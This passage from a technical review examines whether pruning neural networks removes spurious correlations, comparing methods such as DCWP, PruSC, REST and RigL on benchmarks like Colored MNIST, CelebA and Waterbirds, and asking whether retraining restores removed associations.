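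### How counterexamples change what pruning keeps

Bias-conflicting examples, in which the spurious association fails, can supply the missing information without a division into environments. Park and colleagues' first theorem shows that choosing a mask to lower the training error favors keeping spurious weights as long as they predict the training labels. Their second theorem describes the effect of adding bias-conflicting examples.

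In the original data, each spurious feature equals the label with probability $p$. In the new mixture, a share $\phi$ of its values come from a source in which it is always the opposite of the label. It now equals the label with probability $p(1-\phi)$, and the upper bound on the training error becomes

$$\ell(\pi) \le 2 \exp\!\left( -\frac{2\big(\pi_{inv} + (2p(1-\phi) - 1)\sum_i \alpha_i \pi_{sp,i}\big)^2}{1 + 4\sum_i \alpha_i^2} \right).$$

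As before, $\pi_{inv}$ and $\pi_{sp,i}$ are the probabilities of keeping the core weight and each spurious weight, and $\alpha_i$ is the size of a spurious weight relative to the core one. Raising $\phi$ makes the spurious weights less useful for lowering the bound. At

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

their contribution is zero, and the training bound equals the test bound. Keeping a spurious weight no longer improves the bound, so even a slight preference for sparsity is a reason to remove it.

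When $p = 0.95$, the required share is about 0.47. In a data set with 1,000 examples and a single spurious feature, 950 examples would follow the association and 50 would break it. Balancing them would take another 900 counterexamples. Giving the existing 50 a weight of 19 each would produce the same balance, but the mask would depend heavily on those 50 examples and on any mistakes in their labels.

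This theorem has the same limits as the first, and it also assumes that someone knows which examples are counterexamples. In practice, Park and colleagues look for them among the examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. This makes sense in the shape world, because a model that relies on colour will fail where the colour is misleading. But in the colour world the same errors come mostly from mislabelled examples, and giving those more weight would train the network to rely less on its core feature.

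### What each kind of information lets pruning decide

Environments, group labels, counterexamples and interventions all go beyond a single pooled data set, but they answer different questions.

| Information | What someone must know | What pruning can then decide | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | Which source each example came from | Whether a feature's link to the label varies between sources | Sources are too alike, or the core link varies as well |
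| Group labels | The spurious feature and its value in every example | Whether a weight still helps when every group counts equally | A group is empty, or the shortcut is one that nobody labelled |
| Counterexamples | Which examples break the association | Whether a weight helps on those examples | Wrong labels pass for counterexamples |
| Interventions | How to change one feature and leave the rest alone | Whether a weight carries that feature's effect on the output | The altered inputs look unnatural to the network |

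Of these, only environments can reveal an unsuspected shortcut without anyone first picking out a feature or a set of exceptions. But the training loss has to compare associations across environments, because giving the environments different weights isn't enough. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, minimizing the error in the worst environment amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the errors. In the shape world, colour matches the label between 80% and 90% of the time under any such weighting, so it remains the better predictor.

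Group labels allow much stronger reweighting. If every combination of label and colour counts equally, colour matches the label exactly half the time, so its weight in the linear model falls to zero and plain magnitude pruning removes it first. But balancing the data by shape would remove shape in the same way, even in the shape world, where shape is the core feature. Nothing in the result would reveal the mistake. The person who chooses the groups has already decided which feature is spurious, and pruning then removes that feature.

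Reweighting also needs at least one example in every group. The ISIC archive has no malignant lesion beside a coloured patch, so no choice of weights can remove the association. Interventions can supply the missing combination. For example, Nauta and colleagues inserted patches into malignant images. One could prune a network and check whether inserting a patch still changes its predictions.

An intervention can also expose a proxy that predicts the label in every available environment, such as a bird's bill. Covering the bill in the test images would be enough, but someone would first have to identify the bill as a possible proxy.

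## What experiments with known spurious features show

Researchers who plant a spurious feature in a data set know which association a pruned network should lose. Several teams have used such data to test whether pruning removes shortcuts, mostly in image classifiers. Few used iterative magnitude pruning. Most trained a dense network, froze its weights and learned a mask over them, so weights were kept for their usefulness rather than their size.

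### Learning a mask over frozen weights

Le and colleagues describe the standard procedure. Every weight $w_i$ receives a score $\pi_i$, and the probability of keeping the weight is $\sigma(\pi_i) = 1/(1+e^{-\pi_i})$. At each training step, the procedure draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 for every weight, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and computes

$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_i - \log(\log U_1 / \log U_2)}{\tau}\right), \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

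This is Gumbel-sigmoid sampling, in which the noise is distributed so that $m_i$ equals 1 with probability $\sigma(\pi_i)$. A mask entry jumps between 0 and 1, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it. The procedure therefore runs the network with $m_i$ but calculates gradients as if it had used the smooth value $s_i$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply $s_i$ rises.

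Training adjusts only the scores, to minimize

$$L = L_{CE}(m \odot w) + \alpha \sum_i \pi_i ,$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the usual classification loss and $\alpha$ the strength of the sparsity penalty. The penalty pushes every score down at the same rate. The classification loss pushes a score up if the network predicts better with the weight than without it. At the end, the weights with scores above zero stay and the rest go.

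A small weight that magnitude pruning would delete can therefore survive. But "useful" still means useful on the data used to train the mask, and Park and colleagues' first theorem suggests that a shortcut is useful on biased data.

The technique comes from research by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber on whether networks divide into modules. In one of their experiments, which Le and colleagues summarize, they trained a mask on images from every class but one. The masked network did much worse on the missing class and only slightly worse on the others. When airplanes were missing, it often labelled them as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. The errors may have come from a shared shortcut, but a person had to notice what the three classes had in common.

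Modular risk minimization (MRM), the 2021 method that Zhou and colleagues compared with SparseIRM, uses learned masks to counter spurious associations. *REST* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) describes its three stages: train a dense network, learn a mask with the loss above, then reset the surviving weights to their starting values and retrain them. The last two stages can repeat until the network is sparse enough.

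According to Le and colleagues, the inventors of MRM took a network that relied heavily on the colour of digits and found a subnetwork in it that recognized their shapes accurately. But they found it by training the mask on images in which colour and digit were unrelated. The experiment therefore shows that such a subnetwork can exist, but not that anyone could find it with the biased data alone.

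### Masks with and without counterexamples

Park and colleagues tested MRM on biased data, alongside their own method, debiased contrastive weight pruning (DCWP). They used three data sets:

- Colored MNIST, here a version in which each of the ten digits has its own colour. At the strongest bias, only 249 of 55,000 training images break the pattern.
- Corrupted CIFAR-10, which pairs each class of photograph with one type of image damage, such as blur or frost.
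- BFFHQ, a set of faces that the network sorts by age. Almost all the young people in it are women and almost all the older ones men.

For the first two, the scores below are accuracies on test images in which every combination is equally common. For BFFHQ, they cover only the bias-conflicting faces.

| Data set | Bias-conflicting share of training data | Ordinary training | MRM | DCWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
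| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 62.36% | 60.98% | 93.41% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 81.73% | 80.42% | 95.98% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 89.33% | 89.31% | 97.16% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 95.22% | 95.23% | 98.02% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 22.02% | 23.92% | 35.90% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 28.00% | 27.77% | 41.56% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 34.63% | 33.53% | 49.01% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 45.66% | 47.00% | 56.17% |
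| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 52.25% | 54.75% | 60.35% |

Averaged over the nine rows, MRM, which learns a mask without outside information, beat ordinary training by only 0.2 percentage points, while DCWP beat it by 12.9. GraSP, a more conventional pruning method that chooses weights before training to preserve the flow of gradients, did not help either. With 90% of the weights removed, it scored 44.21% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 45.66% for the full network.

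DCWP gets its extra information from examples that a shortcut fails to explain:

1. Train one network to be as biased as possible.
2. Mark the training examples that it gets wrong as probably bias-conflicting.
3. Train a second network in the ordinary way, freeze its weights and learn a mask, with the marked examples oversampled by a factor of 80. A further loss pulls marked and unmarked examples of the same class together in the network's internal representation.
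4. Fine-tune the surviving weights with the same losses.

For the biased network, Park and colleagues mostly used the generalized cross-entropy loss

$$\ell = \frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label and $q = 0.7$. Its gradient equals that of the ordinary loss multiplied by $p^q$. An image with $p = 0.9$ therefore counts at 93% of its usual strength and one with $p = 0.1$ at only 20%. The network concentrates on images that it already finds easy, and most of those follow the shortcut.

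The marking doesn't have to be very accurate. On BFFHQ, the detector correctly marked about 30 of the 96 bias-conflicting faces and wrongly marked about 68 others, but accuracy rose by 8.1 points. The Corrupted CIFAR-10 experiments used a different detector, based on predictions from many epochs. With 1% bias-conflicting images in the dataset, 86% of the images this detector marked were bias-conflicting. Replacing it with an ordinary network stopped early reduced that share to 20% and DCWP's accuracy from 41.56% to 36.21%, still well above the 28.00% of ordinary training.

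### How much of the gain comes from pruning

DCWP changes the training data as well as the network, so its overall score says little about pruning. Park and colleagues separated the two on Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images:

| Fine-tuning | Without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 43.10% | 50.29% |
| Marked examples oversampled | 73.20% | 84.79% |
| Oversampling and the alignment loss | 79.28% | 87.96% |

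Pruning added between 7 and 12 points in every row. But oversampling and the alignment loss produced 36.2 points of the 44.9-point total gain without any pruning. The 50.29% in the first row is not a result for plain pruning either, because the mask was still trained on oversampled data. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.02% with ordinary training to 67.85% with the DCWP losses alone and 79.30% with both the losses and pruning.

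Park and colleagues suggest that pruning helps further because mask training, which freezes the weights and applies a different random mask at each step, makes it hard for a large network to memorize the oversampled exceptions. Their plots of the network's internal representations before any fine-tuning show that the mask alone changed the grouping of test images from colour to digit. This suggests that the mask removed some colour information, although the evidence is a two-dimensional plot rather than a measurement.

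Some of the 7 to 12 points may come from extra training rather than from removing the right weights. The pruned networks went through an additional stage of training on oversampled data, which the unpruned ones did not. Park and colleagues do not report a control with a random mask of the same sparsity, or one that trained the dense network for equally long on the same data.

### Breaking up clusters

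A network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes few errors, so a method that looks for exceptions among the errors has little to work with. PruSC, the method of Le and colleagues, looks at the network's internal representation instead. It assumes that images with the same spurious feature lie close together there, and proceeds as follows:

1. Take each training image's representation in the last hidden layer and sort these representations into eight clusters.
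2. Select about 10% of the training images, with equal numbers from each class. Include every image that falls in a cluster dominated by another class, and draw the rest evenly from the remaining eligible clusters.
3. Freeze the weights and learn a mask on this balanced subset, adding a contrastive loss to the usual two terms.
4. Fine-tune the surviving weights on the same subset for two to five epochs with the ordinary loss.

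The contrastive loss compares an image, whose representation is $z$, with $P$ images of the same class from other clusters ($z^+$) and $N$ images of any class from its own cluster ($z^-$):

$$\ell_{con} = -\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log \frac{\exp(z^\top z_i^+/\tau)}{\sum_{p=1}^{P} \exp(z^\top z_p^+/\tau) + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \exp(z^\top z_n^-/\tau)} .$$

The mask lowers the loss by bringing the first group closer to $z$ and pushing the second away. For example, if one cluster holds blond women and another holds blond men, the loss is lower when the mask keeps weights that represent the two similarly.

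On CelebA, the average cluster was 97.3% pure by gender and 97.0% pure by hair colour. This is weaker evidence that clusters follow spurious features than it looks, because hair and gender follow the usual pattern in 96.4% of images in the training set that Le and colleagues list. Clusters based on hair alone would therefore also be 96.4% pure by gender. Their plots are more persuasive because they show people with dark hair also separating by age and beard, which were not training labels.

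An ablation on CelebA with ResNet18 shows what each step contributes. The network scored 48.5% in the worst group after ordinary training.

| Mask | Fine-tuning on the balanced subset | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whole network | 78.9% | 87.9% |
| None | Last layer only | 79.5% | 83.8% |
| Learned without the contrastive loss | Surviving weights | 41.8% | 91.5% |
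| Learned with the contrastive loss | None | 43.7% | 89.6% |
| Learned with the contrastive loss | Surviving weights | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Learned with the contrastive loss | Surviving weights, with the contrastive loss again | 67.7% | 83.7% |

The fair comparison for PruSC's 89.6% is the dense network's 78.9%, not ordinary training's 48.5%, because all the fine-tuning used the balanced subset. By this comparison, the mask adds about 11 percentage points, similar to the gain in Park and colleagues' CelebA experiment.

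Fine-tuning on the balanced subset brought the dense network to 78.9%, but the network with the mask learned without the contrastive loss reached only 41.8%. Its average accuracy was higher than in any other row, so someone looking only at the average would have preferred it. One possible reason for the 41.8% result is that the sparsity penalty favoured the way of classifying hair that needed the fewest weights, which was through gender, and removed weights that fine-tuning could otherwise have used.

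This conflicts with Park and colleagues' ablation, where a mask learned with oversampling but no alignment loss raised accuracy by 11.6 points. The experiments used different data, networks and ways of finding exceptions, and neither team explains why the results differ. Still, a mask can clearly lower accuracy even when it is learned from rebalanced data.

The mask also didn't remove the shortcut's effect by itself. Without fine-tuning, the subnetwork selected by the contrastive loss scored 43.7% in the worst group, below the original network. The improvement therefore needed retraining on balanced data, although Le and colleagues describe PruSC as extracting a subnetwork free of spurious features. Their ablation also doesn't include a dense network trained first with the contrastive loss and then fine-tuned without it, so it doesn't show whether the two-stage schedule would work without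 pruning.

PruSC also affected features that nobody had singled out. Among blond people with beards, accuracy on hair colour rose from 42.3% to 92.1%. But across groups defined by hair colour and age, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.2% to 82.0%, because the network did worse on older people without blond hair. Accuracy on blond women also fell, from 98.9% to 89.6%, so the method evened out performance across groups partly by lowering it where it had been high.

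### The amount of pruning

Le and colleagues varied the share of weights that PruSC removed on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was best at about 40% to 50%, while average accuracy barely changed until about 70%. Beyond 70%, both fell. Removing between 50% and 70% of the weights could therefore undo much of a network's gain in robustness while barely changing its average accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy can also start to fall because a different group has become the worst. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) found this when an edit to one weight was strengthened past a certain point. Worst-group accuracy alone would not distinguish that case from the return of the original shortcut, so researchers would have to track the accuracy of every group.

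The best amount of pruning varies between methods. DCWP did well on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with about 90% of the weights removed, while Zhao and colleagues' best networks had at least 95% removed. These results suggest that shortcuts don't always disappear at the same sparsity. Someone has to choose when to stop pruning, and choosing by worst-group accuracy requires group labels.

### Results that did not carry over

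Le and colleagues ran DCWP on their own data, starting from the same trained ResNet50 as PruSC. They also included DFR, which retrains only the network's last layer, without pruning, on data balanced using group labels.

| Method | Group labels | CelebA, worst group | ISIC, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 49.7% | 34.4% | 74.9% |
| DCWP | No | 73.2% | 45.1% | 66.4% |
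| PruSC | No | 89.7% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| DFR | Yes | 88.3% | 77.7% | 91.5% |

On Waterbirds, DCWP did 8.5 points worse than ordinary training, and its average accuracy also fell, from 91.5% to 82.2%. Park and colleagues had not tested it on Waterbirds, so this result does not contradict a published score. On CelebA, it reached 73.2%, compared with 79.30% in their own experiment.

Several differences could be responsible. The starting network had a training accuracy of about 99%, so Le and colleagues had to use earlier checkpoints to find enough errors for DCWP. They pruned only about half the weights, far fewer than Park and colleagues did on Corrupted CIFAR-10. They also chose settings without group labels. Whatever the cause, the method's success depends on choices that are hard to make without knowing the shortcut.

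PruSC's result on ISIC is striking because the dataset has no malignant lesions with patches, and reweighting cannot make up for their absence. The contrastive loss might still help because it can use benign images alone. If benign images with and without patches are in different clusters, bringing them together makes the patch less prominent in the representation.

DFR's results weaken the case for pruning as a remedy. With group labels, a dense network reached 91.5% on Waterbirds with no change to its earlier layers, 9.0 points above PruSC. The ordinary network had evidently learned the core features, but its final layer gave them too little influence. Retraining that layer can correct this without removing the weights that carry the shortcut. On ISIC, however, DFR needed artificial images of the missing group.

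The same baseline can also perform very differently in different papers. DisEnt, a method that recombines features from different images during training, scored 86.74% on Colored MNIST with 0.5% bias-conflicting images in Park and colleagues' experiments, 24 points above ordinary training. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, with a similar three-layer network, it scored 43.1%, 2.6 points below ordinary training. A gain of a few points in a single paper is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

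### Removing and regrowing weights throughout training

Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing a re-sparsification loop. Their method, reweighted sparse training (REST), starts with a sparse network and repeatedly replaces its smallest weights with new connections, as RigL does. It also multiplies the loss on bias-conflicting examples by 10 to 80, apparently using known labels to identify them. They compared REST with RigL, which prunes and regrows connections without reweighting the loss.

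| Data set | Bias-conflicting share | Dense, ordinary training | RigL | REST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 45.7% | 36.3% | 48.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 69.6% | 60.1% | 72.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 83.3% | 74.7% | 84.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 93.2% | 89.5% | 93.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 25.9% | 23.5% | 26.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 27.4% | 26.0% | 28.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 31.0% | 30.9% | 33.1% |
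| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 37.0% | 37.4% | 39.4% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 41.8% | 50% | 63.5% |

RigL did worse than the dense network in seven of the nine rows, by as much as 9.5 points on Colored MNIST. These are RigL's best scores across the sparsities tested, so a poor choice of sparsity doesn't explain the gap.

RigL's 8.2-point gain on BFFHQ is an apparent exception, but the network may have stopped using gender only because it could no longer classify faces. It had kept just 0.05% of its weights, about 5,600 of 11.17 million, and random guessing would score 50% on this two-class task. REST scored 63.5% at the same sparsity, which is above chance, so a network that small can learn something about age when the loss emphasizes faces that break the correlation between age and gender.

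The results do not show whether sparsity helped REST, because the tables omit the dense network to which Zhao and colleagues say they also applied the reweighted loss. With 0.5% bias-conflicting data, their introduction reports improvements over ordinary training of 28.3%, 9.9% and 23.7% on the three data sets, but their main results show improvements of 2.6, 0.8 and 21.7 points.

Zhao and colleagues also trained sparse networks on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at fourteen densities, from 0.05% to 90% of the weights. Accuracy was very low at the lowest densities, peaked at about 0.5% and then declined gradually. They attribute the decline to larger networks learning more of the spurious features. That explanation would support the filter claim, but without reweighting, RigL at its best density beat the dense network by only 0.4 points, and only on the least biased version of the data.

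### Masks from many rounds under distribution shift

In *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019) used iterative magnitude pruning on data sources with real differences. They trained networks to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in five product categories, and removed 35% of the remaining weights in each of 20 rounds, which leaves about 0.02% of the original weights. They then applied the masks from one category to networks for a second category, retrained those networks on the second category's reviews, and compared them with networks whose masks came from the second category.

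When applied to a new review category, masks from reviews of books and electronics lost 3% to 5% in accuracy, up to a sparsity of 90%. Masks from reviews of CDs did better than the new category's own masks, even above 99% sparsity. The masks evidently did not depend closely on the category they came from. Up to about 96% sparsity, starting the surviving weights from new random values instead of their original ones also made little difference.

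This doesn't show that pruning had removed category-specific shortcuts. Suppose "scratched" signals a bad review of a CD but means little in a review of a novel. Retraining on book reviews would weaken the association whether or not the mask had preserved it. To test the filter claim, Desai and colleagues would have had to test the trained network on the second category without retraining it, and track a word known to behave differently in the two categories. Their results are more relevant to the diagnostic claim. If a mask transfers this easily, its pattern of surviving weights probably contains little that is specific to the associations in its source category.

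### A common cause of robustness and sparsity

Barsbey and colleagues' work on large training steps shows how robustness and compressibility can go together without any pruning during training. The team measured compressibility after training, by removing a fraction $\kappa$ of the network $f$ in whole neurons or filters and calculating the share of its accuracy that remained:

$$P_\kappa(f) = \frac{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ after pruning}}{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ before pruning}} .$$

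They added up the results for fractions from 0.1 to 0.9, using test data in which the spurious association did not hold. Larger steps raised accuracy and compressibility on Colored MNIST and two other sets of composite images, in networks ranging from simple fully connected ones to one with 101 layers. They found the same pattern in worst-group accuracy when they fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds.

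In their explanation, a network often follows the shortcut early in training, so it is right on most images and wrong on the bias-conflicting ones. Large steps quickly make its outputs more extreme, so the loss on the correct predictions shrinks towards zero while the loss on the wrong ones keeps growing.

Images that break a shortcut can contribute much of the training loss even when they are rare. If a two-class network follows a shortcut that works for 95% of the images, and its output favours the class it chooses by a margin of $k$, each correctly classified image has a loss of $\log(1+e^{-k})$ and each misclassified one a loss of $\log(1+e^{k})$. With a margin of 2, the 5% of images that break the shortcut contribute 47% of the total loss. With a margin of 4, they contribute 92%. Ordinary training therefore in effect oversamples these images, even though no one has labelled them.

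In the experiments, accuracy on unbiased test data closely tracked the peak share of the loss that came from bias-conflicting images during training. Barsbey and colleagues compare the process to a recurring lottery ticket. In their account, whenever the part of the network that serves the shortcut becomes too influential, its confident errors cause a large update that effectively resets it. If this is right, repeated disruption and relearning can weaken a shortcut without removing any weights, but the disruption has to come from the shortcut's failures. The training data must also contain bias-conflicting images, so this would not work for the patches in ISIC.

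Training settings can distort a comparison between pruned and unpruned networks. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting images, ordinary training reached 81.73% accuracy in Park and colleagues' main experiment but 43.10% in their ablation, for which they deliberately chose an optimizer that gave lower accuracy. This 38.6-point difference is several times the effect of pruning. Because pruning usually adds training stages with their own learning rates, a fair test would need to give the unpruned network the same stages.

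### What the designs leave untested

Most experiments on planted features learn one mask and prune once. RigL and REST revise the mask many times, but at a fixed sparsity, and the published comparisons give only final accuracies. Desai and colleagues pruned over 20 rounds, but without a known spurious feature. No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to track worst-group accuracy over many rounds of magnitude pruning and retraining. The closest recent work, *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), compares worst-group accuracy across pruning percentages and across criteria based on weight size and gradients, but these comparisons do not show what retraining restores from one round to the next.

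Accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether pruning has removed a spurious feature. *CutClean* (2026) instead measures how well a classifier can identify the background of a Waterbirds image from the network's internal activity. Removing 20% of the weights lowered that classifier's accuracy by 24.4% and accuracy on the birds by 2.21%. This tests directly for background information, but the researchers had chosen the background in advance as the attribute to hide. A network can also keep information about the background without using it to classify birds.

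Changes in individual predictions can be measured without group labels, but they are hard to interpret. In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026), iterative magnitude pruning removed 80% of a ResNet-18's weights and lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy by only about 0.3 points, yet around 9% of its predictions changed. A random mask with a suitable share of weights in each layer changed 8.6%. Most of these changes may therefore be unrelated to which weights iterative pruning removed, let alone to a shortcut.

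None of the teams asked an observer to identify an unknown spurious feature from the course of pruning. PruSC comes closest because it needs no group labels. However, its clusters come from the dense network before pruning begins, and it does not name the features that members of a cluster share. Its designers recognized gender and beards in the clusters because CelebA already had labels for both.

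## Whether retraining brings a removed association back

Even if pruning weakens a spurious association, retraining on the same data may restore it. In a linear model with a single best solution, one can calculate whether it does.

### When removed weights return

Let $X$ hold the training inputs, one example per row, and $y$ the labels. If no feature is a combination of the others, the squared error is lowest at exactly one set of weights,

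$$w^* = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

Suppose that a loop has removed some weights, trained the rest, and then allowed the removed weights back at zero. Call the weights at that moment $w_0$. After $t$ further steps of gradient descent on the same data, with step size $\eta$ and $H = X^\top X / n$,

$$w_t - w^* = (I - \eta H)^t \,(w_0 - w^*) .$$

For any sufficiently small $\eta$, each step shrinks the difference between the weights and $w^*$, so the weights return to $w^*$. Pruning affects only the starting weights $w_0$, whose influence shrinks to zero during retraining, so repeating the loop any number of times does not change the final weights.

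The earlier example with a 90% core feature and a 95% spurious one shows how this happens. Suppose that someone who knows which feature is spurious deletes its weight by hand, retrains, and then restores the weight at zero. With a step size of 0.1:

| Stage | Core weight | Spurious weight | Training accuracy | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 0.32 | 0.67 | 95% | 50% |
| Spurious weight deleted, core weight retrained | 0.80 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
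| Spurious weight restored, 20 steps | 0.64 | 0.34 | 90% | 90% |
| 42 steps | 0.49 | 0.50 | 95% | 50% |
| 200 steps | 0.32 | 0.67 | 95% | 50% |

Even a perfectly chosen deletion has no lasting effect here. Retraining brings the association back because using it lowers the training error.

A lasting effect therefore needs one of three things. The mask could stay fixed, as in iterative magnitude pruning, although retraining can then shift the association to other features that carry the same information. Training could stop early: at 20 steps the model in the table still relies mainly on the core feature, whereas a model trained from zero on the same data favours the spurious one from the first step. Or there could be many equally good solutions, as in a large network. In a linear model with many solutions, gradient descent ends at the one closest to its starting point,

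$$w_\infty = w_0 + X^{+}(y - X w_0),$$

where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$, so the effect of earlier pruning can persist.

A change in the weights does not always change the predictions. If the spurious feature appears as two identical copies, ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.34. Deleting one copy and retraining raises the other's weight to 0.67. When the deleted copy is restored, its weight stays at zero because the other copy already accounts for its effect, and the model makes the same predictions as before the deletion.

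Loops such as AC/DC, in which pruned weights become trainable again, can therefore change what a network relies on only through early stopping or by affecting which of many solutions training reaches.

### What returns in neural networks

Pruning loops that rewind the weights keep the mask fixed, but their retraining also tends to recover an earlier solution. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) removed 80% of the weights of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They retrained the same sparse network from rewound weights and from new random ones. The rewound networks ended more than five times closer to the original pruned network than the randomly initialized ones did, and there was no loss barrier along the straight line between the rewound and original pruned networks.

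Rewound networks also made predictions similar to those of the original pruned network, disagreeing with it on 9.4% of images, compared with 20.3% for networks with random starting weights. Rewound networks disagreed with one another on 8.9%, so most of the 9.4% is probably ordinary variation between runs. Evci and colleagues therefore expect little benefit from rewinding. They did not test whether spurious features return along with the rest of the solution.

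In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed a concept from DistilBERT, a small language model, and found that retraining restored it. They first fine-tuned the model to find names in text, then set to zero the weights of the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then rose to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining. The concept, which had been strongest in later layers, reappeared in earlier ones, often in neurons that had already responded to similar words.

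Place names are a core feature of this task, so the experiment does not show directly that a shortcut would return. But using a shortcut lowers the training loss in the same way. Results for a second model, DistilGPT2, were less clear. Removing its place-name neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Evidently, the neurons that respond most to a concept are not always the most important for the model's performance.

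An association can also stop affecting a network's output without leaving the network. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) distinguishes a loss of access, which affects all old facts together, from a slower erosion of each fact. It cites earlier research in which a few old examples restored a language model's lost abilities. A network that relies less on an association right after pruning might likewise have lost access to it only temporarily.

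The closest case to a returning shortcut involves image classifiers, which tend to recognize objects by surface texture more than by shape. Researchers had tried to correct this by training on a mixture of ordinary ImageNet photographs and versions with the original textures removed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, compared networks on images whose shape matched one class and whose texture matched another. An ordinary ResNet50 chose the class matching the shape 21.4% of the time, and one trained on the mixture did so 34.7% of the time. A third network, trained on the mixture and then on ordinary photographs again, did so only 20.5% of the time.

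The experiment didn't involve pruning, but it is relevant because an intervention weakened an association and further training on the original data restored it. The third network still did better than the ordinary one on several other tests, so it may have kept better shape features while giving them little influence on its decisions.

### Forget and relearn

*Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (Zhou, Vani and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest published case for repetition. They define forgetting as any operation that lowers a network's training accuracy while leaving some information about the data. They hypothesize that relearning after such a step strengthens features that are useful under many learning conditions. If forgetting mostly removes undesirable information, repeated cycles should improve the network. They count iterative magnitude pruning as an example because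 each round disturbs the network and then retrains it.

Zhou, Vani and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits to see what disturbing its weights would remove. At each training step they copied the network and disturbed the copy, either by resetting a random subset of weights or by zeroing the small weights and rewinding the rest. Both operations reduced accuracy more on difficult images than on easy ones, and more on images with random labels than on correctly labelled ones, even when the undisturbed network classified both groups perfectly.

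They then designed a more selective method, later-layer forgetting, which repeatedly resets the later layers of a network and retrains all of it. They chose the later layers because they reasoned that difficult examples depend more on them. They tested the method with ResNet18 on five image collections with few examples per class. After ten extra cycles, with a standard technique against overfitting, the network was 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained for equally long without resets. On flowers, accuracy was 70.87% compared with 66.89%. Knowledge evolution, an older method that resets a fixed part of the network each time, was less accurate on all five collections than the equally long training without resets. After the first few cycles, its resets hardly lowered training accuracy, so there was little to relearn.

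Further tests on the flowers suggest where the benefit comes from:

- Freezing the early layers and relearning only the later ones brought no significant improvement.
- Resetting the later layers to new random values, freezing them and training the early layers did improve accuracy.
- The improvement was much smaller when the frozen layers had the same random values in every cycle.

The early layers evidently improved because they had to work with different later layers each time. This is good evidence that repetition can do more than extra training does. But the result supports the filter claim only if "undesirable" information includes associations that predict well throughout the training data.

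Repeated pruning and retraining does not appear to reveal which associations are spurious. Zhou, Vani and colleagues define undesirable information in image classification as features associated with memorized examples. In Waterbirds, those examples are likely to be the bias-conflicting images, and forgetting them first would leave the network more dependent on the background. The random weights vary between cycles, but the environment does not. The background therefore predicts the label equally well in every cycle, so relearning should strengthen that association too.

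Resetting the later layers may also miss a shortcut. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, argue that a spurious feature does harm only when it is easier to learn than the core feature, and that early layers learn such features first. They trained ResNet18 on pairs of images stacked one above the other, where both halves always predicted the label. The lower half, a coat or a dress, was the core feature. They then tested the model with the upper half blanked out. Accuracy was 50.75%, about chance, when the upper half had been a handwritten digit, which is easier to recognize than the clothing, and 98.95% when it had been a photograph of an airplane or a car, which is harder. Resetting the later layers would preserve the early layers, where the digit shortcut probably forms.

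A loop can instead target easy features. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) attach a small auxiliary network partway through an image classifier and train it to predict the label from the early layers' output. At regular intervals, they adjust those layers to make the auxiliary network's prediction uniform across the classes, then resume ordinary training. On images that combined an easy digit with a harder photograph, this suppressed the digit and made the photograph easier to decode from the higher layers.

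The sieve removes simple features, whether or not they are spurious. Tiwari and Shenoy acknowledge that a simple feature may be the best predictor, so they choose the sieve's strength and position by accuracy on validation data. If the shortcut also works on those data, validation accuracy gives no reason to remove it. For CelebA, they used accuracy averaged over groups, which requires knowing the groups.

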